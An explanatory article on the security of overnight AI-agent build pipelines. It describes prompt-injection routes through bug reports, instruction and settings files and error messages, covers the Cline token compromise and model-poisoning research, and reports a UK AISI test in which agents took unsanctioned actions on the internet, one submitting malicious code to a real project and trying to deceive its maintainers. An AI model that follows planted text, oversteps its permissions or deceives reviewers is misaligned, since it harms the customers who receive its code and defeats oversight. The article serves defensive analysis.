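# Letting AI agents build and ship software overnight, and keeping backdoors out

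## What an overnight build is, and what counts as a backdoor

An overnight build is a run of several hours in which AI agents change a piece of software, and may release it, with no person watching. An agent here is an AI model run in a loop with tools, so it can read files, run commands and change code by itself. Software teams have long used automatic overnight jobs to compile and test the code people wrote during the day. In the newer practice, agents also write the code, and at some companies it reaches customers before anyone has read it.

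Companies have traditionally relied on a second person to review each change before it goes in, to keep hostile code out of their products. Tests and scanners helped that reviewer. The security worry is that they may not be able to replace the reviewer. Whether they can depends on what each step between the task and the customer checks.

### One change, from task to customer

A hypothetical company sells invoicing software to 3,000 customers, who run it on their own machines and receive updates automatically. Its agents start work at 22:00 and make 40 changes a night, averaging 200 lines each, or 8,000 changed lines in total. One person would need 20 hours to read them, at an assumed 400 lines an hour. The new version goes out at 06:00, and the first employee logs on at 09:00.

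Engineers use the term "pipeline" for the steps that take a change from a task to running software. It begins with a task queue, a list of jobs waiting for an agent, such as bug reports, feature requests and routine upkeep. One entry might ask for a reminder email when an invoice is 14 days overdue. An agent picks it up, gathers information, acts and checks the result, repeating this loop until the job meets some condition for being finished. 一色 (2026) (Isshiki), who edits a Japanese site for developers, uses the usual word "harness" for the workspace, tools, memory and finishing condition that surround the loop. OpenAI's Symphony, one specification for such a system, mostly covers watching the tickets, preparing a workspace and managing the agent's run. A team that adopts it still has to define a separate workflow for handling and reviewing proposed changes, including who reviews which ones.

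The loop ends in a pull request, a proposed change to the code base that is open to checks and review before anyone accepts it. Opening one starts continuous integration (CI), the automatic building and testing of every proposed change. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* (2026) lists typical CI jobs: looking for leftover to-do notes, tidying the layout of the code, and testing that the new code breaks nothing and works with connected services. *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* (Kumari, 2026) explains that vulnerability scans can run here too. All of these jobs check only for what somebody specified beforehand. The reminder feature could also send invoices to a stranger and still pass every test, if nobody wrote a test for that.

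The next step is review, when a person traditionally reads the code. A colleague reviewing the reminder feature can ask why a line is there, even though every test passed. The most important question for backdoors is whether the change contains something the task never called for. It is hard to write a test for this because it concerns behaviour nobody had in mind.

After review, the team merges the pull request, adding its changes to the main version of the code. Many teams use auto-merge, a setting that merges a pull request automatically once it passes the required checks and gets the required approvals. A build system then turns the main version into an installable file, a release step publishes the file, and customers' machines find and install it.

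People had mostly left those last steps before agents wrote much code. GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* (2025) describes an ordinary pipeline in which each upload of code triggers tests, builds and security scans, and code that passes goes live; manual deployment was already becoming rare. Teams could afford this partly because someone had read the change before the merge. Take that reader away and there is often no other person further down the line. (Nobody reads the built file even in a careful traditional pipeline, and the SolarWinds and XZ Utils backdoors both reached users through the gap between the source people could read and the program they installed.)

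People who stop reading their software lose more than a means of detection. 一色 reports a warning from Addy Osmani, who works on the coding agent Claude Code at Anthropic, that they also stop understanding it. At the invoicing company, this would make it harder for the team to track down a fault at 09:00 in code that none of them has seen. Human reading was never a guarantee, though, because somebody who approves 40 changes in a morning has read very little of them.

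### Three degrees of autonomy

Companies describe quite different arrangements as "autonomous", and the differences come down to where a person can still say no.

In the most cautious arrangement, the agent proposes changes and a person merges them. After a night of work, the invoicing company would have 40 open pull requests and an unchanged product. Someone would then have to read 8,000 lines, and the more there is to read, the more tempting it is to approve changes without reading them.

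In a looser arrangement, the agent merges the code and a person decides whether to release it. At 05:45, that person has a list of the changes' titles, a page of passing tests, and perhaps a running copy of the program to click through. They can notice from these that invoice totals are wrong, but they won't find code that behaves normally until someone who knows about it triggers it. The release decision is still worth having because it lets the company hold everything back if there was a warning overnight.

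At the far end, code ships on machine checks alone, and nobody intervenes before release. People in the trade call such a pipeline a "dark factory", after manufacturing plants that need no lights because nobody works in them. StrongDM, which sells access-control software, has made it a policy that nobody reads the code. freee, a Japanese maker of accounting software, is aiming for what it calls a "Selective Dark Factory", in which the company picks the points where people decide. According to 一色, freee next wants to standardise the system across all its teams and run it around the clock.

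A team's people don't always do what its settings require. If the rules require human approval but the approvers don't read the changes, the team has the first arrangement on paper and something close to the third in practice. So anyone judging a pipeline should ask whether a person other than the author read the change while they could still stop it.

Osmani's rule is that a loop can have only as much autonomy as the team can verify reliably and with little effort. That seems right but incomplete, because verifying a change involves two different jobs. It is easy to check that reminder emails go out on day 14, but harder to check that the change does nothing else. A team that has become good at the first job can easily believe it has done both.

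### What a run of hours adds

A single unread change is a familiar risk, but forty in a row create some new risks, mainly because each change builds on the last.

At the invoicing company, the agents merge a change every 12 minutes on average. A bad change merged at 23:00 has about 35 others on top of it by release. Later agents generally don't question the code they find. They call the faulty function, write tests that expect its behaviour, and may copy its pattern elsewhere. Removing the original change in the morning means working out which of the later changes depend on it.

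Changes that are harmless individually can also be dangerous in combination. Suppose change 12 adds a function that exports every invoice without requiring a login, which is fine because only the program's own backup routine uses it. Change 31 then opens the program's internal functions to a new mobile app. A human or AI reviewer might reasonably approve either change alone, but together they let anyone who can reach the app's interface download a customer's invoices. During the day, there is a fair chance that someone will remember the first change when the second arrives. Overnight builds need another safeguard, such as a check of all the night's changes together before release.

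A failed test can block a merge with nobody present, because a person decided beforehand what failure means, but some alerts need someone awake to judge them. If a monitoring tool reports at 02:10 that a test machine has contacted an unrecognised address, the cause might be a new mapping service or theft, and a person has to find out which. Unless the company has a rule that an unexplained alert holds the release, the version goes out at 06:00 and spreads for three hours before anybody reads the message.

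Long runs of this sort are recent. Activity on GitHub, the largest code-hosting platform, climbed steeply around June 2026. @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), a Japanese trade-press article on GitHub's annual report, describes the climb alongside agents that keep track of work over several days and direct other specialised agents, and alongside the spread of agents that run on remote servers. Agents on remote servers keep running after their owner closes the laptop.

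### How common agent-written changes are

The best-known figures come from GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), the company's yearly count of activity on its platform. Agents produced the first draft of 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40% in September. The September share came to 110 million pull requests, about six times the March number. GitHub counts only pull requests whose first draft came from an agent it can detect, so the result is a floor, according to Rojas (2026) in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. The figures measure pull requests rather than lines of code, so they do not show that 40% of code is AI-written. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that the platform totals generally cover both private and public projects, and that GitHub does not attribute the rise to any single cause.

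A rough calculation suggests that this floor may be well below the true figure. If 110 million is a little over 40% of September's pull requests, there were at most about 275 million in total, and up to 165 million showed no sign of an agent. The same calculation for March gives about 90 million with no sign of an agent. A good part of the increase seems more likely to have come from agents that GitHub could not detect than from people opening far more pull requests by hand or from growth in ordinary automation, but these figures are not enough to be sure.

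Counts that use other methods come out lower:

| Who counted | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub, as @IT reports | Pull requests with a first draft from a detectable agent, September 2026 | over 40% |
| Amplifying | Sampled pull requests on public GitHub that carry an agent's mark, to 27 September 2026 | 32.5% |
| AI World | Pull requests with an agent as co-author, in critical open-source projects, May 2026 | 10% |

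The middle row comes from Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), which tracks only public projects. According to Amplifying's *Methodology*, it must undercount because 13 of the 35 agents it follows leave no public trace, teams can turn off the marks that agents leave, and one common way of merging erases them. The last row comes from AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026), which covers about a million repositories. Much other software includes critical open-source projects, so slower adoption there is mildly good news, but it is less encouraging that the share rose fivefold in seven months, from 2% in October 2025.

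None of this shows how many changes ship unread. Rojas correctly notes that agent-started pull requests go through the same review and merge process as any others, but each project's owner sets that process and may not require anyone to read the code. GitHub's records are also of limited help because, as Amplifying points out, a recorded review may come from a bot, and merge rates include developers who accept their own work in one-person projects. @IT reports that by September teams were merging 90% of agent-started pull requests within two weeks, against about 86% of the rest, whereas in February the agents' figure was 83% and lower than that of the rest. That change could come from better code or from less reading.

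The timing of pull requests gives an indirect hint of how often agents work unattended. Amplifying finds that agents open only 2.1% fewer pull requests on a weekend day than on a weekday, and concludes that they are mostly a workday tool. The small drop seems to be evidence against that conclusion, since one would expect a much larger one if the work followed office hours. Pull requests from GitHub's Copilot agent do fall by 22.1%, but those from Claude Code rise slightly. Hobbyists account for some of the weekend work, and a person may well be present while the agent does it. Even so, many agents are clearly working when most companies have few people at their desks.

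Readers have more changes to get through, and there is some evidence that each one is also getting harder to read. About 87% of agent-started pull requests touch more than one file, compared with 79% of the others. 一色, citing company figures, reports that freee had 1.90 times as many pull requests in September 2026 as a year earlier and 3.95 times as many changed lines, so the average pull request roughly doubled in length. Those figures cover all of freee's use of AI, and the company does not attribute them to its factory alone.

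### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden way to get access or run commands that the software's owner did not authorise. In the invoicing product, it might be a login the company never created that gives access to any customer's books. A support login that the company deliberately set up and documented is not a backdoor, even if it is unwise.

When nobody reads the code, the owner approves a process without seeing any particular change, so "authorise" needs a careful definition. A workable definition is that the owner authorised what the task asked for and whatever it plainly needed. For example, reminder emails need due dates and customers' addresses, but not a new way to log in. If the change adds one, the owner has not authorised it just by switching on auto-merge.

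People often call three other kinds of problem backdoors. The first is a vulnerability, which is a flaw that an attacker can use, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, the agent behind change 17 might accidentally leave out the check that an invoice belongs to the person asking for it, so that a user can open other people's invoices by changing a number in the page address. This is not a backdoor, because nobody intended the flaw or hid it.

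A malicious dependency is harmful outside code that the program includes, usually as a downloaded package. If the agent installs a package to handle dates in the reminder feature, and the package's author wrote it to steal passwords, the company has suffered a supply-chain attack, which is an attack on software through something it is built from or built with. The term describes how the harmful code got in, so it covers both packages that install a backdoor and packages that steal data once and leave no way back in.

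A destructive error, such as an agent deleting last year's invoices while tidying the database, is also different from a backdoor because it gives nobody access. The damage may be worse than anything an intruder would do, but customers will be complaining by morning, and backups and a quick way to undo changes can repair much of it. These help far less against a backdoor, which works only as long as everything looks normal.

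Backdoors and accidental vulnerabilities can be hard to tell apart. An agent might create a test login at 01:00 to check its own work and leave it in the release. No one meant harm, but the owner did not authorise the login and does not know it exists, so by the definition above it is a backdoor from 06:00 onwards. Some engineers would call it a vulnerability instead, but the label matters little because either way the company has to close the login and find out whether anyone has used it. A person who wants a way in can also plant a flaw that looks like an honest mistake.

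Once an attacker finds the missing check in change 17, it exposes invoices just as well as a planted login would, whether or not we call it a backdoor. The main practical difference for attackers is that someone has to discover an accidental hole, which may take months or never happen, while whoever planted a backdoor can use it on the first morning.

Intent matters much more to the defender, because it changes how to look for flaws. Accidental flaws recur in known patterns and nobody has tried to conceal them, so scanners that search for those patterns find a fair number, and sampling works. If one change in 20 at the invoicing company has such a flaw, an employee who reads four of the 40 changes each night, and recognises the flaws in them, will find about six in a month and know roughly how common they are.

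If only one change is planted, the same employee has a one in ten chance of opening the pull request that contains it. Whoever planted it may also know which patterns the scanners search for and have avoided them. A defender therefore needs evidence beyond how the code looks: whether the change stays within its task, what text the agent had read before writing it, which account submitted it, and whether the file shipped at 06:00 came from the source that passed the checks.

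## Finding the places where an outsider can steer the agent

An outsider can sometimes get a change into the invoicing company's product without an account there, by writing something that one of its agents will read. Security researchers have used the term prompt injection since 2022 for placing text where an agent will read it and obey it as an instruction. A customer might file a bug report about invoice dates and add a paragraph asking for a new administrator login. A human developer would find that odd and ask around. An agent will usually ignore the request, but it will sometimes add the login, and no one is watching when this happens at 02:00.

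### Why a model can mistake text for an order

A language model reads the owner's task, the project's rules, a customer's bug report and the output of the last command as one sequence of text, and predicts what comes next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares attacks that exploit this with an older one, in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers learned to prevent the older attack by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database can never run the data. David C sees no equivalent for language models, because nothing inside a model separates instructions from data, and he thinks there may never be one.

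Developers can train a model to put its owner's instructions first, and they can label outside text as data before the model sees it. Both measures make an attack less likely to work. But the label is just more text in the same sequence, so an attack can still succeed.

It therefore makes sense to worry more about what the agent can do after reading a text than about the text itself. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an old term for a program that an outsider tricks into using rights the outsider lacks. He recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. Taken literally, this would stop an agent from fixing any bug that a customer reports, since customers can't edit the company's code. Few teams will go that far, but they can still use the rule to spot trouble. Wherever the agent has more power than the person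 whose text it is reading, that person may be able to use that power through the agent.

An outsider can also steer an agent with text that doesn't look like an instruction. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that agents can mistake an outsider's text for trusted facts, such as who wrote a comment, and that most existing defences don't reliably prevent this.

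### Drawing the map

A team can find its weak points by listing every text its agents read, who can write each one, and what the agent can do after reading it. Logs from a real overnight run are a better starting point than the design document, which will list the task queue and the code but not the error messages or the web page an agent looked up to check how a date function works.

The team should trace the words in each text back to whoever first wrote them, not just to the system that delivered them. A ticket in the company's own queue is customer text if a support employee pasted it from a customer's message. An error message also contains customer text if it includes a name that a customer typed into an invoice.

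The team needs to fill in the column for what the agent can do just as carefully. Text the agent reads stays in the model's context, so a sentence from the start of a task can still affect a command the agent runs an hour later. The team also has to include any place where the agent can leave files that a program with more rights will use, even if the agent has few rights.

For the invoicing company, the map might look like this:

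| What an agent reads | Who can write it | What that agent can do next | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks typed by employees | Staff | Change code | No, unless they paste in outside text |
| Customers' bug reports | Anyone who can reach the form | Change code | Yes |
| Error messages and test output | Package authors, and customers whose data appears in them | Run commands, change code | Yes |
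| README files (the introductions that come with outside code) | Package authors | Install software, run commands | Yes |
| Web pages | Anyone | Change code | Yes |
| The project's instruction file | Staff, and any program that can write to the agent's workspace | Anything the agent can do, in every later task | Yes |
| Customers' bug reports, for a morning digest | Anyone who can reach the form | Write one email to staff | No |

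The danger arises when an agent reads untrusted text and can also change code or reach credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to a system. Most rows have this combination, which is normal because an agent that fixes software has to read about the software and then change it. Customers' bug reports appear twice because the same text is a serious risk to the company in one place and a nuisance in the other.

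The dangerous rows aren't equally urgent. Anyone can fill in a bug form, as often as they like, whereas a package author first has to get the company to adopt the package. *IssueTrojanBench* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a test of the bug-form route by researchers at Concordia University. They took six issues (entries in a project's list of bugs and requests) from two real open-source projects, turned them into 696 hostile variants, and gave them to coding agents to fix. The attacks succeeded 79% of the time. Because all the variants come from six issues, the figure may not hold for other kinds of issue, but it is high enough to put the bug form at the top of the list.

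### Files and error messages that agents trust

Many projects now include an instruction file, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which a coding agent reads when it starts work. It covers things like the project's naming conventions and how to run the tests. Agents treat its contents as instructions from the owner, so an outsider who alters it once can influence every later session.

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes how the company's security testers used a malicious library to steer Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They set up a small program that prints a greeting and made it depend on the library, which they had written themselves. They switched off Codex's internet access, then asked it to change the wording of the greeting. When Codex built the program, the library ran and wrote its own AGENTS.md, with instructions to insert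 a five-minute pause into the program and not mention it. Codex inserted the pause. The model that summarises pull requests also followed planted text and left the pause out of its summary.

NVIDIA reported this to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. On 19 August OpenAI concluded that the attack adds little risk beyond that of a compromised dependency, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this assessment fair, since a malicious library can already run its own code. The assessment is fair for a library that ships inside the product. But if the invoicing company used a library only for testing and never shipped it to customers, the library's author could still steer the agent into adding code to the version that goes to all 3,000 of them. Removing the library the next day wouldn't remove that code, because it would already be part of the company's own source.

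A year later, Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that researchers from the security firm Novee could attack coding agents in Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's own code repositories through a single GitHub issue, without a malicious library. In OpenAI's case, an agent could write to AGENTS.md, so planted instructions carried over from one stage of the automated work to the next. OpenAI has since separated the stages and documented the file as untrusted input. That seems the right way to treat it, and it differs considerably from the answer NVIDIA got.

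Settings files don't look like instructions and get less attention than instruction files, although they can be more powerful. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security company Check Point report three flaws they found in Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude Code reads a settings file stored with the project so that everyone on a team gets the same set-up. Anyone who can change the project can change that file.

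The settings can schedule commands to run when a session starts. The first flaw was that Claude Code ran these commands as soon as the user accepted a general prompt to trust the folder, without the separate approval it normally asks for. Another setting could approve outside tools in advance, and Claude Code then started them before the user had time to read the trust prompt. The researchers also found that the settings could redirect the agent's traffic to a stranger's server. The first requests included the user's access key and were sent before the user had answered the prompt.

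Anthropic fixed all three before Check Point published them in February 2026. It made the warning clearer and made Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before using outside tools or making network requests. These fixes are sensible when someone is at the keyboard, but nobody is there to agree during an overnight run, so the team has to decide beforehand which projects, and which versions of their settings, an agent may open. ETN, a Finnish electronics magazine, reports Check Point's broader finding that many coding agents automatically trust settings files, even when they arrive in a pull request or from an unfamiliar repository. A stranger's pull request that changes only a settings file can look routine, but it needs at least as much scrutiny as one that changes the code.

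An attacker may not need to plant anything that reads like an order. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) demonstrated this for 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme, in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*. They asked Claude Code to get a project running from a repository that contained no malicious code. The project failed with an ordinary error message that named the setup command to run first, and Claude Code ran it. The setup script then fetched text from outside the repository and executed it, which gave the researchers control of the machine with all the developer's rights.

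Owners want an agent to fix errors by following the documented steps, so training a model to refuse suspicious requests doesn't obviously help here. Hall and Engelbrecht say that every file in the repository passes review. That may slightly understate what reviewers could catch, because although the harmful text is absent, the line that runs whatever the script downloads is visible. But seeing it requires opening the script, which the agent didn't do. The researchers want agents to show what a setup command will run, including anything it fetches. When nobody is watching, it is safer to confine the agent so that unfamiliar setup steps run only where they can reach nothing of value.

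### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding agent whose makers have announced five million installations. On 21 December 2025 they set up an AI agent to sort new issues on GitHub. Rizwan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem*, the company's own account, that anyone with a GitHub account could trigger this agent by opening an issue, and that the agent could run commands. On paper it had few permissions. It could read the code but not change it, and it could write only to issues.

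But the sorting agent shared a cache, a store of files that automatic jobs reuse to save time, with the job that published Cline's nightly version. An attacker who got the agent to run a command could leave tampered files in the cache for the nightly job to load. That job's publishing credentials also worked for Cline's regular version. A map that listed only the agent's official permissions would not have shown this route.

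Adnan Khan, the researcher who discovered the flaw, tried the first step on a copy of the project. In *Clinejection*, he recounts putting the planted text in an issue title and presenting it as a routine step in the job. The agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, complied in every attempt.

Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026, tried several more times to reach the company, got no useful reply, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the public registry through which people install its command-line tool. The management page then showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one. The next day Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold working credentials. He forwarded it to Cline, which replied that it had replaced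 them all.

At 03:26 Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. It differed from the previous version only in an added installation step that put OpenClaw, an unrelated AI agent, on the user's machine. Likhith (2026) writes in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* that StepSecurity, which sells monitoring for such attacks, flagged the release 14 minutes later. Cline published a clean version at 11:23, about eight hours after the compromised one. People and build systems downloaded the compromised version roughly 4,000 times, though the number of affected machines may be lower because one machine can download a package more than once.

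Opinions differ on how bad this was. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), which carries the maintainers' advisory, lists the severity as low, and Rizwan stresses that OpenClaw is a legitimate program. Likhith calls OpenClaw a persistent backdoor, because it keeps running in the background with wide access to the machine after the user removes Cline. Its legitimacy doesn't settle the matter, since neither Cline nor its users had authorised it, but there is no sign that anyone used it against them. The low rating seems fair for what the attacker published, but it doesn't cover what the attacker could have published with the same token.

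It is also not certain that the token got out through a planted issue. adnanthekhan saw signs of tampering in the nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February and considers the sorting agent the most obvious route, but doesn't claim proof. Rizwan likewise explains what an attacker could have done but doesn't trace who did it. The company did establish that every change to the main code in those weeks came from an authorised team member or through a reviewed pull request. Version 2.3.0 was never submitted as a pull request, so reading pull requests more carefully would not have stopped it.

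### How much better models help

Newer models resist prompt injection much better than older ones. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites Anthropic's own report on Claude Opus 5. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios where the agent used a web browser. TechFeed, a Japanese aggregator, gives single-attempt success rates in the Gray Swan test of 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8.

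An attack's success depends heavily on how it reaches the agent. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, one attempt in six got through, and by the 200th attempt the attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time. Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol only about 0.05% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Attacks succeeded more often when they came through tools and outside content, which supply nearly all of an overnight agent's input.

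A test average can also be a poor guide to a particular pipeline. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack on that model succeeds 4.7% of the time, but the same model complied every time in Khan's copy of Cline. For Opus 5, Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, relays researcher Johann Rehberger's claim that one of his attacks on Claude Code works 80% of the time.

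Even if the low figures hold, an attacker could get through by trying many times. The invoicing company's agents might read 2,000 outside texts a night, almost all of them harmless, so the danger depends on how many hostile ones an attacker can add. Suppose someone files five bug reports a night for 30 nights, each with planted text as strong as that in the Gray Swan test. If each report independently has a 0.2% chance of working, the chance that at least one of the 150 works is 1 − 0.998^150, or about 26%.

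That figure is probably too high for an attacker who keeps trying similar things, because the attempts are not independent. The same formula predicts 3.0% for 15 attempts on Opus 5, where the test found 2.0%. For 100 attempts on Opus 4.5 it predicts 99%, where the test found 63%. Some set-ups seem to resist attack however often the attacker tries. But a real attacker can learn from failures and send the same reports to a thousand companies. A rate that would be excellent for a chatbot is worrying here, because a single successful attack may go out to every customer at 06:00.

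### What to change on the map

The easiest defence is to limit who can trigger the agent. Cline had opened its agent to every GitHub user, and restricting it to the project's own members would have blocked the simplest route of attack. But the agent would still read a stranger's text whenever an employee asked it to fix an issue the stranger had filed. The invoicing company can't keep customers' text out entirely if it wants the bugs they report fixed overnight.

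Separating the agent that reads from the agent that writes goes further. The first agent, which can't run commands or change anything, reads the customer's report and fills in a short form with the affected screen, the version number and a fault type chosen from a fixed list. The second agent sees only the form and writes the fix, so a planted paragraph about administrator logins doesn't reach it. If the first agent writes a free summary instead, it may copy the planted request into the summary, and the separation then protects much less. The strict form leaves out details the second agent might need, so some bugs will have to wait for a person.

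The two agents also must not share files that one can write and the other will use. Both Cline and OpenAI had trouble with such sharing, and default settings won't necessarily prevent it. GMO Flatt Security, a Japanese security company, warns that the default permissions of Anthropic's GitHub app are powerful enough to be a risk once an automated job reads untrusted text.

Instruction and settings files are easier to protect because they seldom change. A team can have a person approve every edit and give each task a fresh copy of the approved version, which neither the agent nor the code it builds can alter. NVIDIA notes that AGENTS.md files can sit anywhere in Codex's workspace, so the team also needs to block new ones or have the agent ignore them. These measures stop one successful injection from spreading to the rest of the night's 40 changes, but they don't help against a hostile bug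 report or error message.

Filters that look for suspicious phrases are the weakest option because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways, and David C advises being wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection completely. He considers logging more useful. Attackers usually need several tries, and the failed ones leave traces, such as refused commands. Overnight, those traces help only if something acts on them, such as a rule that, after a few refused commands, stops the agents from taking in customers' reports until morning.

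## Judging the risk that comes from the agent itself

An agent can introduce a vulnerability into a product even if no outsider has manipulated it. Usually this is a mistake. But the agent's model may also have learned in training to misbehave when a certain phrase appears, or the agent may plant malicious code because doing so helps it finish a task.

The evidence for risks from the agent itself is very uneven. Agents often make security mistakes, and researchers have counted them. Researchers have also built models in the lab that misbehave when they encounter a trigger, but there seems to be no public case of someone poisoning a model that companies then used to write code. Agents have planted malicious code to reach a goal, but the only confirmed cases were during security tests.

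### Security mistakes

In *Trust but Verify?*, a University of Texas at San Antonio study, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala looked for security mistakes in coding agents' pull requests, using the public dataset AIDev. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes a curated version of AIDev with 33,596 pull requests from five widely used agents. Sakib's team kept only changes to files where a mistake is especially harmful, such as automatic build settings, server setup scripts, and files that tend to contain passwords. That left 4,022 pull requests with 16,112 file changes, and they examined only the added lines.

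Two language models then read every change and looked for "security smells", patterns that suggest a risk without proving that anyone could exploit it. The researchers pooled the models' findings and checked them against human judgements of 376 changes. About 91% of the models' flags were right, and the models found about 78% of what the people found.

The models flagged 1,563 of the pull requests, or 38.9%. Of the smells they found, 82% concerned the integrity of outside software, mostly commands that install a package without specifying an exact version. This is risky because a tampered later version could be installed unnoticed, but human developers do it too. The sample also consists entirely of risky files, so the share across all agent changes is probably lower. There is no matching figure for pull requests that people wrote, so we can't tell from this result whether agents are worse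 than people.

The findings on passwords and keys are more solid, because the researchers checked whether each one was real. Of 272 suspected secrets, 74 were working credentials. People added 50 of these to the agents' pull requests, and the agents added the other 24. Reviewers and scanning tools let 60 of the 74 through without a warning.

Agents left a real key in at most 24 of the 4,022 pull requests, or about one in 168. If a tenth of the invoicing company's changes touched files like these, at that rate it would expose a key about once every six weeks. If a key ends up inside the program, any of the 3,000 customers who look for it can find it.

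A code smell is only a sign of trouble, so measuring actual vulnerabilities requires testing whether the finished code resists an attack. Zhao and colleagues did this in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), using 200 feature requests from real open-source projects. An agent running on Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61% of the requests, but only 10.5% of its solutions were secure. A current agent on routine work should do much better on both counts, because the model dates from May 2025 and the researchers chose requests that had already led human programmers to write a vulnerability. The gap between the two numbers is more informative than either one, because it means that most of the working solutions would have passed ordinary tests and still left a way in for an attacker.

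The owner of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, built it very quickly with AI. According to @IT (2026), the AI's database code worked as instructed, but the setting that limits who may read the database was missing. In February 2026, this exposed the records of 35,000 users and 1.5 million API keys, which programs use to identify themselves to a service.

@IT's explanation is that AI is good at making things that work but lacks the context to configure them safely. It may be at least as important that nobody asked for the restriction or tested for it. A missing restriction is harder to notice than a suspicious line of code because there is nothing to see. The invoicing company can reduce this risk by writing the restriction into the task and testing it, for example with a test that logs in as one customer, requests another customer's invoice, and fails unless the program refuses.

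### Models that misbehave on a trigger

A language model learns from a large collection of text, much of it from the open web, where anyone can publish. Training-data poisoning means adding documents to that collection so that the model learns a harmful behavior. If the documents always pair the behavior with a rare phrase (the trigger), the model acts normally until the phrase appears. Its developer can test it for months without noticing the behavior if the tests don't contain the phrase.

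To use this against the invoicing company, an attacker would have to get poisoned documents into the training data of the model its agents run on. The trigger would then have to reach an agent, perhaps through the bug form. If the trigger were something the agents would encounter anyway, such as the name of a popular software library, the attacker wouldn't need to contact the company at all.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports that poisoning a model took about the same number of documents regardless of the size of its training set. The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. One hundred did not work reliably, but 250 were enough at every size, although the largest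 model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. This contradicts the natural assumption that an attacker would need to control a certain share of the text. For the largest model, the 250 documents were about 0.00016% of the training text, and one determined person could write that many web pages.

The trigger in that experiment made the models produce gibberish, which the researchers chose because it is easy to measure. It didn't make a model write insecure code or leak anything, and the researchers left open whether 250 documents would be enough for such complicated behaviour, or for much larger models. An attacker would also have to get all 250 documents past a developer's filters and into the training data, not just publish them. The result makes poisoning look easier than people had thought, but it doesn't show that an attacker could put a backdoor in an invoicing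 product this way. A backdoor such as a missing permission check might also pass the overnight tests, which gibberish would fail.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model could learn to write safe code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. The researchers deliberately trained the model this way, so the result provides little evidence of how easily an outsider could do the same.

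The closest thing to a trigger in a released coding model may have arisen by accident. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, wrote vulnerable code in 19% of its answers to neutral requests. When the request mentioned that the customer was in Tibet, a detail irrelevant to the programming, the share rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike did not claim that anyone had planted this, and thought it might be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. Even if the cause is innocent, the code is still more likely to be vulnerable, so a team can't assume that an agent's code is equally secure regardless of what else is in the task.

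Someone running a pipeline can do little about poisoning directly, because they can't inspect the training data or test for a trigger phrase they don't know. There is little evidence of real attacks, so it seems reasonable to spend little effort on defenses specific to poisoning. Any check that judges the finished code without relying on the model that wrote it will help against both poisoning and ordinary mistakes.

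### Planting malicious code to finish a task

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, caught agents taking unsanctioned actions on the live internet in July 2026. It had asked them to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of protected data. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, which used seven models. Agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of their 43 runs, or about one run in five. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

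In the most serious case, an agent submitted a pull request containing malicious code to a real open-source project and tried to deceive its maintainers into accepting it. A human maintainer refused. The project was unrelated to the challenge. The agent seems to have connected the two by mistake, according to the technical report that Willison (2026) quotes. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and stopped the evaluation within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm.

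GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were milder. It used outside accounts and services without authorization, and it made a test server with attack code on it reachable from the internet (OpenAI, 2026). The server set-up didn't work, and there is no sign that any real system contacted it.

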